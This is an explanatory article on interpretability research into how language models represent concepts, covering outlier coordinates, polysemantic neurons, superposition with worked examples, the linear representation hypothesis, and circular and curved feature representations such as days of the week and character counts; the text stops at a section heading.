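In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found the same effect in four older models with 768 coordinates each. They compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the later layers, one to five coordinates dominated the similarities, and in two layers of XLNet a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Removing one coordinate from that layer changed the similarities so much that the new ones explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones.

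The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had much less influence on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how far the predicted probabilities moved. The AI safety company Conjecture reports, in *Basic facts about language model internals*, that setting outliers to zero has a large effect on a model's loss. Both findings can be true, since a coordinate can be important without having 99% of the influence.

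The outliers in the four older models were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation. So even the coordinates that stand out most seem to encode little that a reader would want to know. Researchers can reduce the distortion by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

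Outliers also cause problems for engineers who compress models, because a format with few possible values has to cover the whole range. Rotation helps by spreading a large value over many coordinates. *Adaptive Layer-Wise Transformations for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) cites two methods that use it, QuaRot and SpinQuant.

### Neurons have fixed axes but mixed meanings

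The rotation argument doesn't apply to the neurons inside a feed-forward block, because the block applies a non-linear function to each one separately. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons can therefore change what the block computes. This makes a single neuron a more natural place to look for a concept than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

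Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so it can't give each feature its own neuron. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking for a common theme in the texts that activate it most, which can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one clear meaning.

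Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this method can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied BERT, an older language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Their "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not neurons inside a feed-forward block, but the method is the same. On the website Quora, "neuron 221" responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people pulling objects out of a pocket or briefcase.

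Two annotators looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 82% of the random directions' sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Each dataset covers its own region of BERT's vector space, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and have something in common.

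Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. In each dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed such a trend. For 5.9% of the pairs, the trend went in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, compared with about 3% expected if the two datasets were unrelated. Some neurons therefore track a word across different kinds of text, but most of the apparent patterns depend on the dataset.

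Later work found feed-forward neurons with more consistent roles. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that each promote one particular next token, using prompts from at least two kinds of text for each neuron. It examined the neurons only when they were highly active, so they might also respond to other things when they are less active.

### Removing half the coordinates

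Text embeddings keep most of their performance when half of their coordinates are removed. If each coordinate stored its own concept, this would erase half of the concepts. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six embedding models on 14 search and 12 classification tasks, with ten random choices of which coordinates to remove. The halved embeddings kept 95% to 98% of their original classification score. On search, five of the models kept about 95% or more, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87%.

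One would expect this if the information is spread widely. A random half of the terms in a dot product adds up to roughly half the total for every document, so the order of the search results stays much the same.

Takeshita and colleagues propose a different explanation. They removed one coordinate at a time and found many whose removal improved the results, including 430 of E5-large's 1,024 coordinates on classification. A random half would then include harmful coordinates as well as useful ones. But removing any single coordinate of E5-large changed its classification score by less than 0.001, so many of the coordinates that seemed harmful may have no real effect, and the score may have improved by chance when they were removed.

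The redundancy has limits. In a follow-up, *To MRL or not to MRL* (2026), Takeshita and colleagues report that performance holds up well until about 70% of the coordinates are removed. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that E5-large lost about 13 points on classification when only 128 of its 1,024 coordinates were kept.

Text generation was much less robust. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final activation vector in two language models, along with the matching half of the unembedding matrix. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 68% to about 58%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 72% to 71%. On school mathematics problems that require a written solution, both fell from about 76% to below 5%. Small errors probably accumulate over a long answer. If each token has a 98% chance of being right,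 the chance of getting 200 in a row right is about 2%.

### Mapping one model's vectors onto another's

Two models trained separately generally have unrelated coordinates, even if they have learned similar things. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings of the same texts from different models. Between GTE and GTR, the average cosine similarity was 0.04, about what unrelated vectors would give. Three models that had all started from BERT had similar coordinates because of that shared starting point. Their average similarities were between 0.38 and 0.68, and nearly all their embeddings could be matched without any translation.

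Jha and colleagues built a system called vec2vec that translates embeddings from one model's space into another's. It never receives the same text in both spaces. Instead, it trains on a million embeddings from each model, all of different texts, with several goals:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding to the other space and back should return the original.
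- The dot products between embeddings should stay the same after translation.

After vec2vec translated embeddings from GTE to GTR, their average cosine similarity with the correct embeddings was 0.75. In 91% of cases, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates. This match rate is more informative than the average similarity, because a simpler method reached a similarity of 0.70 without matching any embedding correctly. Without the goal of preserving dot products, vec2vec also made no correct matches. Its success therefore depends on the two models placing texts in similar positions relative to one another.

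Jha and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that different text models share a universal structure. But the translations are less reliable than this suggests. Training was so unstable that they kept the best of several attempts, and with only 10,000 GTE embeddings, 1% of the matches were correct. On medical records, some pairs of models also reached only 1%, though others matched every record. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embedding spaces using only linear transformations.

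Murphy and Brostow tested whether a rotation is enough to match one language model's activation vectors to another's. They used the Jacobian lens, which gives each word a direction that makes the model more likely to output it. For 56 pairs of models from different families, they found the rotation that best matched these directions for 6,000 words. They then rotated the first model's directions for 300 other words and used them to steer the second model. A direction for "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". In the middle layers, the rotated directions' effects on other words had a correlation of 0.78 with the effects of the second model's own directions. The best linear map, which can also stretch and skew, reached 0.85, so the rotation achieved about 92% of that correlation.

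The method also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for two objects, such as "elephant" and "dog", from a language model and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added it to one half of a picture of two dogs, the model's answers placed an elephant in that half. This worked in 92% of tests across different pairs of objects. The agreement was much weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without text, where a rotated direction had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. The rotation also has to be fitted to words or classes whose directions are known in both models, and it doesn't reveal what an unknown direction means.

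## How can a vector hold more concepts than it has numbers?

A space with 4,096 coordinates can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A language model probably has to represent far more features of text than that, because its training data covers so many people, places and topics. It can do this by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the readings of other features change slightly too.

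### Nearly perpendicular directions

Two random directions in a plane can form any angle, but in a space with many coordinates they are almost always close to perpendicular. We can see why by building vectors of length 1, using a coin toss to set each of their d coordinates to 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each either 1/d or −1/d, and most of them cancel. A sum of d random +1s and −1s is typically about √d away from zero, so the dot product is typically about √d/d, or 1/√d. With 4,096 coordinates this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees.

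We can also work out how many directions fit if no two may have a cosine similarity beyond some limit ε, positive or negative. For one random pair, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is at most N²e^(−dε²/2). If this number is below 1, at least one possible draw has no such pair. Mathematicians call this a union bound, and it guarantees room for about

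N = e^(dε²/4)

directions. With 4,096 coordinates and a limit of 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and N is about 28,000. With a limit of 0.2, the exponent is 40.96 and N is about 6 × 10¹⁷. These are guaranteed minimums, so more directions may fit. Doubling the number of coordinates squares the guaranteed number, so 8,192 coordinates have room for at least 784 million directions with cosines below 0.1.

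But the overlaps can't all be zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the Welch bound, which gives a minimum for the largest overlap. Among 28,000 directions in 4,096 coordinates, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.014 or more.

### How interference adds up

Suppose each active feature adds its direction to the vector with strength 1, and an analyst reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. The reading is the feature's own strength plus the sum of the cosines between its direction and those of the other active features. If the directions are random, these cosines have random signs and partly cancel, so in 4,096 coordinates, k active features typically produce a false signal of √k/64. The table shows the size of this signal for 28,000 random directions.

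| Active features | Typical false signal | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.125 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 20 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 4,200 |

An analyst can easily tell which features are present when ten are active, but when 1,000 are active, thousands of absent features also look present, even though all the directions are still nearly perpendicular.

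Some combinations are much worse than average. If ten active features each have a cosine of 0.1 with an absent one, the readout for the absent feature is 1, the same as if it were present. Keeping all cosines below 0.5/k keeps the false signal below 0.5 for every combination of k active features. By the formula above, 4,096 coordinates guarantee this for five active features out of 28,000. Ten active features would need 16,384 coordinates, because the requirement grows with the square of k.

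Reading a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it can remove some of the interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). When both are active, the vector is (1.6, 0.8), and its dot product with the "cat" direction is 1.6 instead of 1. A probe with the weights (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy", so it gives exactly 1.

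No choice of storing and reading directions can remove all interference once features outnumber coordinates. Garg and colleagues prove that even with the best directions, the number of coordinates has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. Adding a bias and a simple non-linear function to each probe doesn't help much.

### Three features in a plane

Two dimensions are few enough to work out every case. Let "French", "banking" and "poetry" have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The last column shows the readings after ReLU sets negative ones to 0.

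| Active features | Vector | Readings: French, banking, poetry | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and banking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, ReLU removes all the interference and the readings are perfect. With two, the readings still show the right features, but at half their true strength. With three, the directions cancel and the vector is the same as for a text with none of the features, so no method could tell those two cases apart.

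The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 0.03% of texts, and only those texts get wrong readings. The alternative is to give "French" and "banking" perpendicular directions and not store "poetry" at all. This gives wrong readings for the 1% of texts that are poetry, about 34 times as many as superposition. If each feature were present in half of all texts, both arrangements would be wrong half the time, and with even more common features superposition would be worse.

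Superposition therefore needs features that are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Many features of language seem to be very sparse. For example, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models know about several of the paper's authors, although their names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

### Training a network to pack features

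The triangle shows that superposition can be useful, but not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists x of n artificial features. Each feature was 0 with a probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress each list into a vector h with only m coordinates and then reconstruct it:

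h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, which is how we read the features in the triangle. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. Training minimised the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers gave to feature i.

In one experiment, a network compressed five features of different importance into two coordinates. When all the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were active less often, it stored more than two. When all five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

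In a pentagon, one active feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features farther away. ReLU removes the negative readings, but removing the positive ones requires a negative bias. If the directions are 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, for example, the active feature reads 1 and all the others read 0. However, a feature of strength 0.5 would then read only 0.28. The trained networks had a slight negative bias, which is a compromise between these two errors.

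Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had coordinates, however sparse the features were. As sparsity increased in a ReLU network with 20 features and 5 coordinates, the less important features overlapped first, and the more important ones followed.

The simplest case has two features and one coordinate. Depending on the features' sparsity and importance, the network either dropped one or stored them as opposites, with one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. The change from one solution to the other was abrupt. Shi and colleagues calculate how well one can read a pair stored as opposites when each feature is 0 or 1. If each is present 1% of the time, a readout with ReLU explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50%, no matter how rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that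 a feature is missing.

With 400 equally important features and 30 coordinates, the directions formed groups with regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a coordinate each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction vector, Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3 of a coordinate. The values clustered at a few fractions, which match these shapes:

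| Shape | Features | Coordinates used | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different groups were perpendicular to each other, so a feature interfered only with the others in its group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these tidy shapes are at least partly a peculiarity of their model. In real text, many features tend to occur together. When the researchers made features appear in pairs, the network placed the two features in each pair side by side. When the features were less sparse, it merged each pair into a single direction, so an analyst would find only one feature where the data had two.

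Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. The Redwood researchers also found that the conditions for superposition depend on the non-linear function. Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and colleagues found that, in a model with a quadratic function, features share coordinates only if their kurtosis is above 3. Sparse features usually meet this condition. A feature that equals 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise has a kurtosis of about 98, while one that equals 1 in half of cases has a kurtosis of 1.

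A network can also calculate with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which would take 200 neurons if each feature had its own circuit. When the features were sparse enough, the networks used the same neurons for several features and gave useful approximations for more features than they had neurons.

Calculation seems to need more neurons than storage, though. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that detect which pairs of features occur together. A layer with m neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m. But if a network with a fixed number of layers must be able to handle any selection of pairs, the number of pairs cannot grow quite as fast as m².

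Interference also makes a network easier to attack. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their overlaps all shift one reading in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy networks' vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Why an outsider can't simply unpack the vector

Mathematicians studied a closely related problem long before language models existed. In compressed sensing, the task is to reconstruct a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them, assuming that most of the numbers are zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, suggests that superposition is arguably this idea applied to neural networks.

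Suppose an analyst knows the triangle's three directions and wants to recover the feature strengths behind the vector (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of (1, 1, 0) for "French", "banking" and "poetry" would produce it, but so would (2, 2, 1) and (1.3, 1.3, 0.3), because adding the same amount of all three features leaves the vector unchanged. If strengths can't be negative, the solution with the smallest total is (1, 1, 0), which is correct. Dot products and ReLU gave only (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the same vector.

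With suitable directions, a search of this kind can recover k active features out of N from a number of coordinates proportional to k ln(N/k). Ignoring constant factors, this is about 115 coordinates for 10 active features out of a million, while a fixed set of linear probes would need between about 500 and 1,400 by the bounds of Garg and colleagues. A layer of a language model mostly applies matrices and simple non-linear functions, so it can't run a long search. The model presumably relies on features that such simple operations can read.

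To use the same operations, or the more powerful search, an analyst would need to know the directions. But training adjusts the model's matrices without recording which directions correspond to which features. Without this dictionary of directions, a vector has many possible explanations. For example, (0.5, 0.87) can be explained exactly as "French" plus "banking", or just as exactly as a single feature, "French banking", with its own direction halfway between the two.

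Comparing many vectors helps the analyst find the features' directions. If only one of the three features is active at a time, all the vectors lie on three lines from the origin, and the analyst can read the directions from those lines. If dozens of features are active in every vector, no vector lies on such a line, and the analyst has to infer the directions and strengths together.

Finding the features one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the analyst has identified "French" and removes everything along its direction, (1, 0), to make the remaining features easier to find. "Banking" becomes (0, 0.87) and "poetry" becomes (0, −0.87). They were 120 degrees apart but are now opposites, so a text with both looks as if it had neither. If the directions were perpendicular, removing one would leave the others intact.

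Standard methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, return at most one direction per coordinate. Researchers therefore try to learn a larger dictionary of directions from many activation vectors, mainly with sparse autoencoders. In an early test with artificial features, included as a comment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

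### Do real language models use superposition?

The toy experiments are convincing because the researchers chose the features and could check what happened to each one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real model, because nobody has a complete list of its features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

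Some of the earliest evidence comes from word vectors. Arora and colleagues (2018) proved, for a simplified model of how text is produced, that the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each meaning. They used sparse coding, another method for learning a dictionary, to recover the meaning vectors from real word vectors.

Some overlap is certain at the output of a current language model. If a model has 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 columns of its unembedding matrix can't all be perpendicular. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, treat each token as a feature. The squared cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so Liu and colleagues predicted that the loss would fall in proportion to 1/d as models get wider. In openly available models, the loss fell in proportion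 to 1/d^0.91, close to their prediction. But they examined only the unembedding matrix, and the match doesn't show that interference causes the loss.

The evidence for middle layers is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in early layers of the Pythia models that responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' activations separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations they tested. We would expect this if features are spread over shared neurons. However, as Shi and colleagues note, the study wasn't designed to show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

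Researchers have extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than its vectors have coordinates. *Representational Capacity* (2026) concludes that the features' directions must therefore be nearly perpendicular, but this doesn't follow. If there are more directions than coordinates, some must overlap, and they could overlap heavily, for example in tight clusters.

The number of features is uncertain too, because researchers choose the size of a learned dictionary before training it. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, but only about 12 million are in use. "Gemma Scope", which presents a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that a dictionary with 30 million entries wouldn't prove that a model has 30 million features, since many of the entries probably overlap.

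Many researchers first suspected superposition because they saw polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, for example when features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting parameters can also assign two features to the same neuron, and that training can leave them there even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

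In some cases, a neuron that seems polysemantic may just be responding to a word's form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied neurons that are active for two meanings of the same word, such as "bank". Standard measures count all such neurons as evidence of superposition. The study found that most of them encode the word itself regardless of its meaning, and attributed only a small remainder to superposition. The neurons that encode the word itself were 6 percentage points worse at distinguishing its meanings than neurons that responded to one meaning.

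Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition. The better argument is that language has very many rare features, and that small networks trained on rare features pack them together. This makes superposition likely in language models, but it doesn't show how many features they store or how much those features interfere.

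To help test this, researchers could check whether mixture-of-experts models use less superposition, as Elhage and colleagues predicted. These models activate only some groups of neurons for each token, so giving a rare feature its own neuron adds little computation when the feature is absent. Four years after the prediction, Shi and colleagues found no study that had tested it directly.

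## Is every concept a straight direction?

In Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, every feature has its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent concepts this way. It seems to hold, at least roughly, for many concepts. But models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, on circles or other curves, and a single direction captures only part of such an arrangement.

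### Three claims about directions

The hypothesis goes back to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". So you can answer "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing woman − man + king and finding the word vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result. How well this works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and below 30% on a larger one called BATS.

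Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three claims that people make under this name:

1. **Difference.** Pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as king/queen and man/woman, all differ by vectors that point the same way.
2. **Reading.** The dot product of an activation vector with a fixed list of weights gives the probability of the concept, after a standard conversion.
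3. **Intervention.** Adding a fixed vector to an activation vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

A direction can be useful for detecting a concept without being a good way to change it. If most of the French texts in a dataset are about men, a probe for gender may partly detect French. It would still predict gender well on that dataset, but adding its weights to a vector might change the language too.

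Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. A single feature that is not a direction would refute the strong version but not the weak one, which is almost impossible to refute.

### How the three claims connect

At the last layer, simple algebra links the first two claims. If h is the final activation vector and u a token's unembedding column, the token's score is h · u. The total that softmax divides by cancels when we compare two tokens:

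log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The difference vector is therefore also a set of probe weights. If the difference vectors for all male/female pairs are parallel, a probe can use one direction to read gender for every pair.

The third claim requires a vector that raises this reading without changing any other. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A good steering vector for gender has a positive dot product with the gender difference and a zero dot product with the difference for every concept causally separable from gender. It may point in a different direction from the gender difference.

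### Why the ordinary dot product may be the wrong measure

Suppose the male-to-female difference is (1, 0), the English-to-French difference is (0, 1), and the final activation vector is (3, 1). The readings are 3 for female and 1 for French. Now replace every unembedding column (x, y) with (x + y, y) and every final activation vector (a, b) with (a, b − a). The two differences become (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation vector becomes (3, −2), and the readings are still 3 and 1. Every token keeps its score, so both versions have the same training loss. But the angle between the two concepts has changed from 90 degrees to 45.

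Normalisation rules out this kind of skewing inside the residual stream. After the last normalisation, however, the model only takes dot products with the unembedding columns, so any invertible matrix could transform the vectors without changing the output, provided the columns were adjusted to match. A cosine similarity between two concepts there may therefore reflect an accident of training.

Park and colleagues look for a measure that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French tells us little about its gender. From this they derive a replacement for the dot product, which they call the causal inner product:

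⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

Here C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding columns, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how strongly the coordinates vary together. If the original coordinates in our example were uncorrelated and had a variance of 1, the skewed version has

C⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 2]

and the causal inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0 again. Multiplying the gender difference by C⁻¹ also gives the steering vector, (1, −1). Adding it to (3, −2) raises the female reading from 3 to 4 and leaves French at 1. Adding the difference (1, 0) itself would raise both.

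Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words pointed in a shared direction far more than the differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish difference also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the male-to-female difference didn't. When they added the gender steering vector after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

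Most concepts that should be perpendicular were nearly so under the causal inner product, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The reading and steering tests don't have this problem. However, all the experiments concern the final layer, and the theory doesn't cover the middle layers either. A family of inner products also satisfies the theory's requirements, and Park and colleagues chose a simple one.

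*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) extends the argument to other parts of the model. For example, an attention head computes each score as the dot product of two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If you multiply every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, the scores stay the same. But the angle between two queries can change, so it isn't a property of what the model computes.

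### Days of the week on a circle

Sometimes a concept looks non-linear only because the researcher has chosen the wrong concept. According to Lee and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on an existing model of moves in the board game Othello. The probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A piece's colour depends on whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't express that combination.

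In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude together might not qualify, because they could be two independent features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles on which the days of the week and the months of the year lie in calendar order.

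Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero. Each day is then 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees from the next.

| Day | First axis | Second axis | Axis tilted by 12.9° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
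| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first axis, so that axis alone doesn't separate them. Tilting the axis, as in the last column, gives all seven days different values, but it puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The value on the tilted axis also changes unevenly, falling by 0.19 from Monday to Tuesday and rising by 0.54 from Friday to Saturday. With both axes, moving forward by a day is always the same 51.4-degree turn.

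To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The test had three steps:

1. Take the activation vectors at the word "Monday" (or another day), keep the five directions along which they vary most, and fit a linear map from these to the positions on a circle.
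2. Replace the vector's position on the circle with that of another day, such as Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.
3. Run the remaining layers and check how far the scores shift from the original answer towards the answer for Thursday.

In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When the researchers moved the vector to arbitrary points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. The models therefore use the circle to identify the day. Finding a circle wouldn't have been enough to show this, because GPT-2 has one too and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about the same as guessing.

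### What the circle leaves out

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months using ordinary addition rather than by turning around the circle. To work out six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the vector from a month question into a prompt such as "3 + 5 =", the model often output 14, the sum from the month question, and never a month.

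This is consistent with the earlier experiment, which changed the starting day but not the calculation. The model also uses circles to add, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, instead of every 7 or 12 like the day and month circles. Someone who had found only the month circle would know where the model stores "August" but would probably guess wrong about how it does the calculation.

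The spaces between the days on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

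They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the vector halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size along a separate "early–late" direction shifted it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the vector usually moved closer to the centre and stayed near the angle for one of the days, rather than at an angle between them.

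Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The steering result is strong evidence against reading the angle as a time of day. It is weaker evidence about curves in general, because there is no eighth day for the gaps to represent, and they have not yet tested a continuous concept such as colour.

### Counting characters along a curve

The number of characters in a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. To predict line breaks in a document with a fixed line width, a model must track this count, even though it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

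When the researchers averaged the model's activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation among them. Even so, a linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of its variance. A curve like this can rise steadily in one direction, which is enough for the probe, while it winds through several others.

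A winding curve keeps nearby counts farther apart than a straight line of the same overall extent, and it needs only a few dimensions. If the 150 counts lay on a straight line of length 1, neighbouring counts would be less than 0.007 apart, and a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them well but use up 150 dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they replaced the part of the vector that represents the count with the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line. The probe's direction alone doesn't show that some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the line is nearly full.

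Other studies suggest that such curves, which mathematicians call manifolds, are common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds such curves for several concepts that vary continuously and shows that moving a vector along one changes the model's behaviour. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes from experiments with numbers that straight directions are often inadequate, even when a linear probe works locally.

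### Categories and hierarchies

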